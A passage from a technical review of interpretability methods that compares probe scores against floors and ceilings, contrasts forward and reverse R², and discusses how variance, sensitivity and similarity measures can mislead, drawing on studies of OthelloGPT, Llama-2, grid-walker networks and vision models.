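| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |
| Conditional gain in R², linear probes | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The probe recovered about the same share of what was left after the ceiling fell, although R² and the conditional gain, which fell just as sharply, suggest on their own that the network's representation got much worse. Most of the lost headroom came from the lower ceiling, meaning that the reported effects contained less information about $\tau^2$. When Garg probed for $\tau^2$ itself, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.34, but the share hardly changed (84% and 85%).

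This result covers only what a probe can decode. The squared error of the network's own effect estimates rose from 1.03 to 2.1 times that of a reference estimator that knows $\tau^2$. Missing information can't explain this increase. We calculate that an ordinary weighted average that ignores $\tau^2$ would have come within roughly 10% of the reference on the shifted data. The network kept its share of the information about the weights but combined the studies badly.

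Normalising can also make two very different scores similar. Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in individual cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how much each gene's activity varies between cells. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Sequencing depth, a technical property of the measurements, predicted the same quantity with an R² of 0.60 on the first dataset and 0.13 on the second. As shares of headroom, the probe's scores were 57% and 52%.

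### What spelling reveals about places and dates

Garg estimated floors for published probes of language models from the text alone. To get the floor for Gurnee and Tegmark's places and dates, Garg trained linear and nonlinear predictors on the original training data, using counts of every run of two to four characters in a name. These counts can capture clues such as the state in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg set the ceiling to 1.

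| Target | Spelling floor | R², Llama-2-7B | Share, 7B | R², Llama-2-70B | Share, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 70% | 0.91 | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 63% | 0.86 | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | −17% | 0.36 | 4% |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 46% | 0.83 | 58% |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 75% | 0.89 | 86% |
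| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 21% | 0.75 | 54% |

For world and US places, the probes recover 63% to 77% of the headroom, so the activations contain much more than these predictors could learn from spelling. For New York City, the floor's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37. The larger model's score falls inside that interval and the smaller model's falls below it. Garg points out that the larger model may just make better use of borough names and numbers in the text, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had taken its better result as a sign that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities. Gurnee and Tegmark's own test fits Garg's explanation. When they held out whole boroughs, the proximity error was 0.43 to 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected from random predictions.

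In the table, the 70B model has a higher R² for world places than for release dates, but a lower share of headroom. This may reflect the data more than the network. Gurnee and Tegmark put all works by the same artist or author in either the training set or the test set, so clues from one work couldn't raise the floor by helping to date another by the same person.

These floors also differ from the ones in the formulas. The character counts contain practically the whole name, so an ideal predictor could do as well from them as from the full input. The exact headroom would then be about zero. Garg instead estimated how well ordinary predictors can learn the target from spelling with the available training data. The remaining headroom therefore includes any knowledge of the world that the language model gained in its own training.

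### Other floors for the same map

For the same places, Barenholtz used a baseline that averages the fixed vectors of the words in each name. He also tried entity vectors, which assign one fixed vector to each Wikipedia article and so distinguish between places that share a name. We calculated Llama-2-7B's share of headroom above each baseline, again with a ceiling of 1:

| Floor for world places | Floor's R² | Llama-2-7B's R² | Share of headroom |
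|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88 | 71–76% |
| Spelling | 0.61 | 0.88 | 70% |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.89–0.90 | About 50% |
| True country | 0.96–0.97 | 0.88 | About −250% |

(The entity vectors cover only 89% of the places, which is why Llama's score differs slightly in that row.)

Llama-2 clearly adds something to what simple predictors can learn from spelling, but it is less accurate than someone who knows every place's country. The entity vectors are a generous floor because they come with the identity of each place, which Llama-2 has to infer from the name. They were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. For historical figures, they nearly match Llama-2, with an R² of 0.80 against 0.82.

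The last row confirms that these estimated floors don't follow the amount of information in the text. A well-informed reader could identify the country from most names, so an exact spelling floor should be nearly as high as the country floor, but the estimates are 0.61 for spelling and about 0.96 for country.

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, in R² when predicting the coordinates of places. But their median error is 2,450 km, compared with 1,190 km for Pythia. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so two sets of predictions can have similar R² even when the median error of one is about twice that of the other.

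### Truth, users and pain

Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent whether a statement is true along a single direction in their activations. Garg trained predictors to judge truth from the words and characters of their statements. These predictors scored close to chance on most of the datasets, but reached 97% to 99% accuracy on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A probe trained and tested on those comparisons therefore can't show much beyond what the wording already predicts.

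The wording is much less useful for prediction when the test uses a different kind of statement. When Garg trained the text predictor on the number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 49%. The published probes scored 97% in the same test, recovering 94% of the headroom between the text predictor's accuracy and 100%. This is good evidence that the probes pick up something more general than the wording.

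The formula is misleading when the clues in the text reverse. A text predictor trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, probably because the same pairs of numbers now had the opposite answer. With a floor of 0%, a coin toss would appear to recover half the headroom, so Garg reported the raw scores for this test, which were 7% for Llama-2 13B and 55% for Llama-2 70B. The 13B model's probe scored far below chance, so it had probably learned much the same clue as the text predictor.

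Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but Garg's predictors, which used only the text, scored 92% to 98% on the same conversations. This text floor leaves the probes almost no room to do better. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with these attributes, so the text was full of clues by design. Some of the clues lay in the writing style of the model that wrote each conversation. When Garg trained the predictors on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested them on ones by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%.

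The floor and ceiling are so close together that the normalised scores are almost meaningless. The gender probe scores 2 points above its floor, which is 27% of the gap, while the education probe scores 1 point below its floor, which is −24%. Garg concludes that the published scores neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

Better test data can leave more room for a probe to outperform a simple baseline. Barenholtz re-examined a claim that 25 language models have a direction for pain, based on how well it separates painful situations from matched controls. The direction's AUC was 0.91 to 1.00 across the models, but averaged word vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88. When painful situations were compared with intense positive experiences instead, the word vectors' AUC was only 0.66 to 0.71, while the direction still separated the two in every language model.

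### Othello: who placed a disc and who owns it now

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained OthelloGPT on 20 million random games, and the model's top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty had an error rate of at least 20.4%, hardly better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes reduced the error rate to 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on an untrained network. Nanda and colleagues later found the linear "mine or yours" encoding.

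Garg chose a floor that separates two parts of the task. A move tells you who placed a disc on which square, but later moves can flip the disc, and only a player who tracks the flips knows who owns it now. The floor predictor knew whether each square had been played, by whom and how many moves ago, but it did not simulate flips. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the list of moves determines the board. Garg then trained new probes on OthelloGPT's activations and measured accuracy instead of R²:

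| Target | Probe | Accuracy | Floor without flips | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white / empty | Linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −30% |
| Black / white / empty | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Mine / yours / empty | Linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 92% |

The linear probe for "black or white" shows no sign of tracking flips, and even its accuracy of 0.74 overstates how well it identifies colour. About 46% of the squares are empty, and these are easy to recognise because nobody has played on them. If the probe gets all of them right, it identifies the colour of only 53% of the discs, which is barely better than a coin toss and below the floor's 64%. The linear probe for "mine or yours" must be right on at least 97% of the discs, which would be impossible without information about flips.

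Garg also used two simpler floors. One used only the move number and the position of the square, and the other added the most recent moves. As the floor got stronger, the linear probe's share for "black or white" dropped from 33% to 24% to −30%, while its share for "mine or yours" was 96%, 96% and 92%. The choice of floor therefore hardly affects the "mine or yours" result, but it determines whether the "black or white" share is positive or negative.

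The negative score doesn't mean that OthelloGPT lacks information about the colours. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a similar network and found that a linear probe could identify whose turn it was with over 99% accuracy. A linear probe can therefore read both the turn and the "mine" discs, though only a nonlinear one can combine them into colours. Garg's nonlinear probe recovered only 45% of the headroom, but it had relatively little training data. Nanda and colleagues' figure of 98.7% for a nonlinear probe would be about 93% of the headroom above the same floor, as good as the linear result for "mine or yours".

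Nanda and colleagues took the difference between the two encodings as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Before anyone had thought of "mine or yours", comparing the linear "black or white" score of about 75% with the floor would have shown that the score was no evidence that the network tracked the board. The comparison would not have shown which encoding to try instead.

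### A floor from another trained network

A floor can also come from a network whose training didn't reward learning the target. Baldwin trained a network on Othello games in which the players favoured one corner of the board. A linear probe identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy. But the same kind of probe reached 93% on a network trained only on unbiased games, because a cluster of discs near one corner reveals the preference.

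The trained network recovers about 86% of the remaining headroom, which suggests that it represents the preference itself. Baldwin could push the network towards a new favourite move by changing its activations, but it never fully lost its preference for the old one, and the intervention also disturbed its representation of the board. A high share of headroom therefore doesn't guarantee that the activations represent the target separately.

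### Errors in the reference points

The floor depends on the predictor used to compute it as well as on the information that predictor receives. For "black or white", Garg compared a linear probe with a nonlinear floor. Using a linear predictor for the floor instead lowers it from 0.80 to 0.76 and raises the probe's share from −30% to −7%. Most of the deficit therefore came from using a more powerful predictor for the floor than for the probe.

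Even the linear floor depends on how the researcher encodes the information. Garg's features recorded whether the current player placed a disc, so a linear predictor has the same difficulty recovering the disc's colour from them as a linear probe has recovering it from the activations. If the features had encoded colour instead, the linear floor would probably have been about 0.80, as it was for "mine or yours".

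An estimated ceiling that is too low inflates a probe's share of headroom. On the original meta-analysis data, the exact ceiling for the main target was an R² of 0.82, but the best linear predictor from Garg's summary of the full input reached only 0.63. A linear probe on the activations reached 0.60, so its share of headroom is 95% with the linear ceiling and 73% with the exact one. The higher figure compares the network only with what a linear predictor can get from those features. For the published language-model probes, Garg avoided this error by setting the ceiling to 1, which can only make a positive share too small, although an underestimated floor still inflates it.

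A probe can also fall below the floor and yet contain exactly what the floor lacks. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent quantities, one with 80% of the variance and one with 20%. The floor knows the larger quantity, and the activations hold only the smaller one:

| | R² | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.80 | 0% |
| Probe on the activations | 0.20 | −300% |
| Probe on the activations and the floor's information | 1.00 | 100% |

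The last row combines the two methods by dividing the result of conditional probing by the headroom. With exact reference points and ideal predictors, this share is never lower than $U$, and the two are equal if the activations retain all the relevant information used to set the floor. When Garg ran this check on Othello with linear probes, adding the activations to the record of who placed each disc lowered accuracy on "black or white" by 0.001 but raised it by 0.18 on "mine or yours". For "black or white", which had a negative score, the activations therefore added no information that a linear probe could use.

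Garg didn't report this check for the New York City places. Llama-2-7B's activations predict those locations less well than spelling does, but a probe given both could still do better than one given only spelling.

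## Predicting the target from activations, or activations from the target

Floors and ceilings measure how much of a target a probe can recover, but not how much of the activations the target accounts for. A probe can decode a target perfectly whether the target accounts for nearly all of a layer's activations or only a small part of them. Regressing the activations on the target distinguishes these cases.

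Forward R² is the usual probe score. Reverse R² swaps the roles of the activations $a$ and the target $z$:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|a - \hat a(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|a - \bar a\|^2}.$$

Here $\bar a$ is the mean of the activations, and $\hat a(z)$ is the best linear prediction of them from the target. With one activation and one target number, both scores equal $r^2$. With more activations, the two scores can differ greatly.

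### A perfect probe and 4% of the variance

Suppose a layer has only two activations:

- The first equals the target, which has a variance of 1.
- The second is five times an unrelated quantity with a variance of 1, so its own variance is 25.

A probe can predict the target exactly from the first activation, so forward R² is 1. The target explains 1 of the 26 units of variance in the activations, so reverse R² is about 4%.

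That 4% depends on the scale of the activations, much as squared error depends on the units of the target. If the second activation shrank to a fifth of its size and the next layer's weights on it grew fivefold, the network would compute the same outputs, but reverse R² would rise to 50%. Standardising each activation to a variance of 1 before the regression would also raise it to 50%.

*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compares vision models with macaque brains by predicting the models' units from the brains' neurons. The models' activations predicted about 50% of the variance in the responses of inferior temporal cortex neurons, but the neurons often failed to predict individual model units. Prediction between two monkeys worked equally well in both directions, so Muzellec and Kar attribute the asymmetry to the models. In York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial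 intelligence* (2026), Kar argues that models aren't good hypotheses about the brain if prediction works in only one direction.

### Why enough random features can decode almost any smooth target

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) make a similar argument about probes. They start from a known result about random features, which are functions of the input with randomly drawn parameters, such as the cosine of a random weighted sum.

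Many smooth targets equal an average over the endless supply of possible random features, with each feature multiplied by its own coefficient. A layer with $d$ random features holds a sample from that supply. Averaging over the sample therefore gives an estimate of the target, just as a poll of $d$ people gives an estimate for a whole population. For a target with $k$ coordinates, the expected squared error is at most

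$$\frac{k K^2 B^2}{d},$$

where $K$ is the largest size a feature can reach and $B$ measures how hard each coordinate is to build from these features. The best linear probe does at least as well as this average. Doubling the width therefore halves the bound, even though the network has learned nothing.

The result guarantees only that good weights exist. A probe may need many labelled examples to find them, and real networks may be too narrow for the effect to dominate.

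Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the target was the position of a random point in a square. A frozen layer of 256 random cosines scrambled the position, and a two-layer network processed the result. The researchers compared untrained networks with networks trained to output the position, at widths from 4 to 1,024.

By a width of about 100, the forward R² of the untrained networks was close to 1, so it no longer distinguished them from the trained ones. Their reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. The scrambled input had a reverse R² of about 0.25, so the untrained networks had barely changed the target's share of the variance.

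Training didn't guarantee a high reverse R² either. At a width of 1,024, forward R² was 1.000 for all the trained networks, but reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.78 without it. The researchers argue that reading a target from a low-variance direction takes large weights, so the penalty pushes the target into directions with more variance. Both kinds of network solved the task, so the difference in reverse R² reflects how training arranged the answer in the activations, not whether the network found it.

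### Ceilings, leading directions and new conditions

Reverse R² needs a reference point because a target with few coordinates can't predict activations that vary in many directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations' $i$-th principal component and the target has $r$ independent coordinates, the highest possible reverse R² is

$$C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

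Linear predictions of the activations from an $r$-dimensional target stay within $r$ dimensions, so reverse R² can't exceed the share of activation variance in the first $r$ principal components. For example, if 768 activations vary equally and independently, and 12 of them are the target's coordinates, reverse R² is only 1.6%, which is the maximum for a 12-dimensional target.

Dividing reverse R² by its ceiling can reverse or erase a difference between networks. In a repeat of the simulation, the network without weight decay had a reverse R² of 0.786 and a ceiling of 0.797, or 99% of its ceiling. The network with weight decay reached about 100%. Almost all of the gap in their raw reverse R² came from variance outside the first two components.

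Kutluozen and colleagues use two other tests. The first, spectral concentration, rescales the first $r$ principal components to equal variance and measures reverse R² on those components alone, which gives the average share of variance in each component that the target can predict. The second, the transfer test, trains a forward probe under one condition and scores it under another.

Neither test was reliable at every width. Spectral concentration for untrained networks rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024, against about 1 for trained networks. The transfer test applied probes trained on points near the centre of the square to points further out. At large widths, untrained networks did nearly as well as trained ones.

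They call a network a "linear world model" of a target if the target linearly explains most of the variance in the network's activations. Low scores on these tests can rule that out for a given target, but high scores can't establish it.

### Pretrained vision models

For a test on real models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles, underwater and Wild West. Each scene had four people and two animals, and the target was their positions, a total of 12 numbers. The table compares pretrained networks with untrained copies of the same design. DINOv3 is a family of vision models from Meta trained on images alone, CLIP is an OpenAI model trained on images with captions, and ResNet-50 is an older design.

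| Network (pretrained / untrained) | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
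| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

Position can be predicted more accurately from the large DINOv3's activations than from the small one's, but it explains a smaller share of the large model's activation variance. Forward and reverse R² therefore rank the two models in opposite orders. A larger model may represent more things besides position.

Pretraining raised reverse R² in all six transformers the researchers tested, by 0.145 to 0.235. The transfer test was less clear-cut, since the untrained CLIP did almost as well as the pretrained one. (The researchers leave ResNet-50 out of their counts because its untrained version ran with uncalibrated normalisation.)

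The forward comparison depended on the probe's penalty. With a fixed ridge penalty, the untrained middle-sized DINOv3 had a forward R² of 0.33. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised this to 0.66, compared with 0.91 for the pretrained version. Untrained activations have much less variance, so the same penalty shrinks their probes more. Reverse R² hardly changed.

The transfer test uses correlation because the scale of the activations differs between styles. Without recalibration, the probe on the middle-sized DINOv3 had an R² of −58.8 in one direction of transfer. After the researchers rescaled the predictions on half of the new style's images, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, so the probe had kept some information about position but got the scale badly wrong.

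On three standard collections of simple images, reverse R² favoured the untrained version of the middle-sized DINOv3:

| Images (pretrained / untrained) | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

In images of one object against a plain background, the object's position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. The raw pixels of 3D Shapes have a reverse R² of 0.84, so a network that leaves its input largely unchanged can score highly without learning anything. On MPI3D, dividing the scores by the ceiling reverses the ranking again.

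The result also depends on how researchers encode the target. In the main analysis of 3D Shapes, which encoded each cyclic factor as a sine and a cosine, the pretrained network's reverse R² was 0.56 lower than the untrained network's. When every factor was encoded as a single number, the pretrained network's reverse R² was 0.08 higher.

Results on photographs of celebrities were closer to those on the drawn scenes. With 40 yes-or-no attributes as the target, pretrained networks reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, compared with 7% to 11% for untrained networks. Pretraining therefore seems to make these attributes more prominent in the activations, though still far from dominant.

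### Walkers on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses both directions to study what networks store about a simple world. A walker takes 20 random steps on a grid and must finish at a set point. The networks receive up to eight moves and predict the next one. The paper trains them on three versions of the task: one with a single endpoint, one with two possible endpoints and one with obstacles.

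An ideal predictor needs only the walker's position $(x, y)$ and the number of steps taken, $t$. The paper's first target expresses these as three numbers, $x/t$, $y/t$ and $\log t$. The second target, also with up to three numbers, contains only what is needed to calculate the probabilities of the next move. It holds less information than the first because different positions can have the same next-move probabilities.

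The paper points out that a high reverse R² limits what else the activations can contain, while a high forward R² does not. If three numbers predict nearly all the variance in dozens of activations, little variance remains for anything else at a comparable scale. The dimension count used to separate joint from factored beliefs relied on similar reasoning.

Just after the transformers' first attention step, the three position-and-time numbers had a reverse R² of 0.86 to 0.99. This is because attention averages the moves so far, which gives the displacement divided by the number of steps.

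Recurrent networks predicted the next move about as well, and probes could decode both targets from their activations. But reverse R² was only 0.48 to 0.79 for the position-and-time target. For the next-move target, it was 0.91 with one endpoint, 0.43 with two and 0.13 with obstacles. In the obstacle task, the next-move target thus accounted for only about an eighth of the variance in the activations, even though it determines the network's predictions and had a forward R² of about 0.99 in networks with 64 units.

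Before fitting the reverse probe, the researchers averaged the activations over all paths that reach the same position at the same time. These reverse scores therefore leave out any variance due to the order of the moves. The researchers argue that a position-based target could never explain that variance, but a network that also stored the order would still score highly.

### Why equally useful features get unequal shares

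In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann used reverse R² to study features that a network had certainly learned. They trained a small network on lists of 32 bits to report the value of one bit (the easy feature) and whether four other bits contained an odd number of ones (the hard feature). It learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

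*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance at the last layer before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5%. Yet both features play the same role at that layer, since the network reads out each with one set of linear weights, so a linear probe could decode both perfectly.

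Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learns the features. It learns the easy feature first, and that feature's share of the variance keeps growing as the network learns the hard one. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Another part of the gap comes from the reverse probe. A network can compute whether a count is odd through different intermediate steps, and the activations for those steps don't vary linearly with the final answer. Lampinen and colleagues could count this variance when they replaced the answer with a separate label for every pattern of the four bits. The gap then vanished in networks that were taught the hard feature first.

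Features that were present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. The researchers suggest that networks learn common features earlier. But some of the difference follows from rarity alone. If a feature shifts the activations by a fixed amount whenever it is present, and it is present with probability $p$, the resulting variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one, so the rare feature would explain 36% as much variance even if the network represented both in the same way.

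The bias doesn't always favour features that are easy to learn. In networks that classified the colour, texture and shape of an object, colour was the fastest to learn. Colour explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape explained the most in ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers. Reverse R² would therefore rank these features differently in two designs that had learned the same features.

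The hard feature controlled the output despite its low variance. By shifting the activations along either feature's direction, Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answer about that feature on every input without affecting its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift. When they kept only the first two principal components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. Anyone who had simplified the activations this way before looking for features would have missed the hard one.

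### Whether a represented variable should dominate

Some methods measure a concept's importance by its share of the variance in activations. *ICON decomposition* (2026), for example, tests ways of finding the concepts that image networks rely on. Its ground truth for a concept's importance is the share of variance in the standardised activations that comes from changing that concept.

This share of the variance matters for two reasons. If random features make almost any smooth target decodable, a claim that a network organises its activations around a target needs stronger evidence than a probe score. Variance can also affect what later classifiers learn from the activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a network's activations, with the easy and hard features predicting the new label equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more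 on the easy one.

But in language models, activations can vary a lot along directions that have little effect on the output. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions hold 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2, and that removing the variation along them barely worsens the model's predictions. An interpretation that explained only those two directions would have a reverse R² of 0.9, while one that explained everything else could score at most 0.1.

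Quemy also added small changes of equal size along different directions and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved:

| Directions changed | Average effect on the output, in nats |
|---|---|
| Eight directions with the highest estimated effect on the output | 6.0 |
| Eight random directions | 0.56 |
| Eight directions with the most variance | 0.12 |

The top row is unsurprising, because Quemy selected those directions for their effect. The informative result is that the high-variance directions did worse than random ones. In the final layers of Pythia and Qwen, however, the directions with the most variance are roughly the ones that matter most to the output.

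*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives another example. Directions chosen by how sensitive a model is to changes in its activations accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance in a set of concept vectors, but had a larger effect than the rest in the task tested.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves a condition under which variance and importance agree. Suppose an intervention replaces an activation with its mean. If the loss is roughly quadratic, its average increase is

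$$\frac{1}{2} \times \text{curvature} \times \text{variance},$$

where the curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the activation changes. If the curvature is the same for every activation in a layer, ranking by variance is the same as ranking by importance. If it isn't, a direction with a tenth of the variance and ten times the curvature matters just as much.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which importance is variance times sensitivity. It reports that keeping only eight dimensions, with about 95% of GPT-2's variance, raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to 3,441. (Quemy measured 29.3 for the intact model on a different test.) It also reports that sensitivity is about the same in all 768 dimensions and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But under its formula, uniform sensitivity would leave importance as concentrated as variance.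 Quemy's results fit the formula better because they show low sensitivity where GPT-2's variance is highest.

Giving every dimension equal weight, regardless of its variance, wouldn't solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out that in their network with two yes-or-no outputs, all but two dimensions of the last layer are irrelevant to behaviour, so this method would mostly measure noise. They also doubt that a different similarity metric would be enough, since the bias persisted with cosine similarity.

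One could instead build sensitivity into reverse R² by weighting the squared error in each direction by how much that direction affects the output. In the example with two activations, if the next layer ignored the second one, the weighted reverse R² would be 100% instead of 4%. If the output were equally sensitive to both, it would stay at 4%.

Quemy uses this kind of weighting to compress activations, and it works well at the final layer, where a direction's effect on the output is easy to calculate. Middle layers are harder because a direction's effect varies from one position in the text to the next. Keeping the directions with the highest average effect worked no better than choosing directions by variance, although compression models trained with the averaged weights did improve.

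## Testing the metrics on known answers and with interventions

When two metrics favour different interpretations of a network, researchers need evidence beyond the scores to decide which metric to trust. They can plant a known answer and check whether a metric recovers it, or maximise a score and check what the maximum guarantees. They can also change the network's activations and observe its behaviour.

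### Planting the answer

In this example, the two earlier targets, A (variance 0.04) and B (variance 1), have a correlation of 0.5. A researcher simulates activations that hold only A, with enough noise that a probe for A has an R² of 0.9, and then does the same with B.

| What the activations hold | MSE for A | MSE for B | R² for A | R² for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.775 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
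| B | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.23 | 0.90 |

Squared error picks A in both rows, so it is right only when A happens to be the answer. R² is right both times.

R² can fail such a test too. Suppose the activations encode a target with two independent coordinates of equal variance, and a probe reaches an R² of 0.9 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The pooled R² is 0.7. A rival target containing only the first coordinate scores 0.9 and wins, although it omits half of what the network stores.

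Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a much larger test of this kind, called model recovery. Many studies fit vision models to human judgments and treat the best predictor as the model most like human perception. Avitan and Golan asked whether this procedure would find the right model if one of the candidates really had produced the judgments:

1. They collected the final-layer activations of 20 vision models for 1,854 photographs of objects.
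2. They fitted a linear transformation of each model's activations to 4.5 million human judgments. In each judgment, a person had seen three photographs and picked the odd one out. A model's pick is the photograph outside the most similar pair.
3. They made each model's choices as variable as those of people, who agree with the majority 67.8% of the time.
4. They chose one model as the truth and generated artificial judgments from it.
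5. They fitted all 20 models to the artificial judgments from scratch and scored them on new photographs.

They ran 600 simulations for each amount of data. Guessing would find the true model 5% of the time.

| Artificial judgments available for fitting | How often the true model scored highest |
|---|---|
| Thousands | Less than 20% |
| 100,000 | Less than 50% |
| 4.2 million | Less than 80% |

The errors were systematic. One version of CLIP often ranked first on data that other models had generated, and four of the 20 models had an average rank worse than second on their own data.

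With unlimited data, the true model should do at least as well as any rival because it can learn the transformation that produced the judgments, but limited data may not be enough for it to do so. Avitan and Golan found that models were harder to recover if fitting them to human judgments had greatly changed which images they treated as similar. A rival that already resembled human judgments before fitting probably has less to learn. Reducing every model to 500 principal components didn't improve recovery, so the number of weights doesn't explain the failures.

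Less flexible fitting identified the true model more often but predicted human judgments less well. With the most flexible fit, several models came close to the best possible accuracy on the human data, and none was significantly better than all the others. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would therefore choose the most flexible fit, which is the worst for telling the models apart.

Some researchers doubt that this trade-off is unavoidable. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes mapping a model to a brain the way one would map one animal's brain to another's. This limits how much a model can be fitted to the brain, and the reason for the limit doesn't depend on which model scores best.

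A linear probe is also a flexible fit, so comparing layers or networks by probe accuracy carries a similar risk. The one with the highest accuracy may be the one whose activations are easiest to fit with the available data. The recovery rates themselves don't apply to probes. They come from discrete choices and one set of 20 models, which were compared on how well they predicted the same judgments, whereas rival interpretations of one network usually have different targets.

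Researchers can run their own recovery test by simulating activations under each interpretation, with realistic noise and as many examples as in the real experiment. If a metric often favors the wrong interpretation in the simulation, its result on the real network is weak evidence. Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it, because simulated activations contain only what the researcher put in. The simulation also always includes the true interpretation among the candidates, while in real research nobody may have proposed it yet.

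Trained networks make a more realistic test. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 measures of similarity between representations on groups of networks whose representations should differ between groups. For example, some networks learned from correct labels and others from random ones. A good measure should give two networks from the same group a higher similarity score than two from different groups. The correct answer is less certain in this kind of test, because the researchers have to assume that the differences in training produced different representations.

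### Pushing a score to its maximum

The measures in *ReSi* compare whole representations, such as the activations of two networks or of a network and a brain, without a specified target. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, studied what a high score on such measures guarantees. They started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity score with recordings from monkeys' brains, stopping when it was close to its maximum of 1. As the score rose, they tested whether a linear decoder could read facts about the monkeys' task from the artificial data.

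They compared several measures, including these:

- Linear regression predicts the recordings from the artificial data and reports R².
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) calculates the similarity between every pair of inputs in each dataset, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree.
- Angular Procrustes rotates one dataset to fit the other as closely as possible, then converts the remaining angle between them into a score.

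In one experiment, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots on a screen. Cloos and colleagues measured the similarity score at which artificial data held 90% of the recordings' information about which one the monkeys had to attend to. Depending on the measure, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1. Even with a single measure, angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 for one set of recordings and more than 0.8 for another.

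On that second set, CKA and unpenalised regression scores could come close to 1 while the artificial data held less of this information than the recordings. Even a high score from penalised regression on held-out conditions did not always guarantee that the artificial data held as much.

The explanation lies in how the measures weight variance. Suppose someone replaces one principal component of a dataset with noise of the same size. If $v_k$ is that component's share of the total variance, the similarity between the original and the altered data is approximately

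$$\text{CKA} \approx 1 - \frac{v_k^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}, \qquad \text{angular Procrustes} \approx 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(1 - v_k).$$

Take a dataset with three components that hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the variance, and destroy the smallest:

| Measure | Score after the loss |
|---|---|
| CKA | 0.98 |
| Linear regression, pooled R² | 0.90 |
| Angular Procrustes | 0.71 |

If that component held all the task information, CKA would be 0.98 even though that information was completely lost. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) connect such measures to probing by showing that CKA and several related measures amount to an average, over many possible targets, of how well the best linear readouts from the two systems agree. This average can be high even when the readouts disagree on the target of interest.

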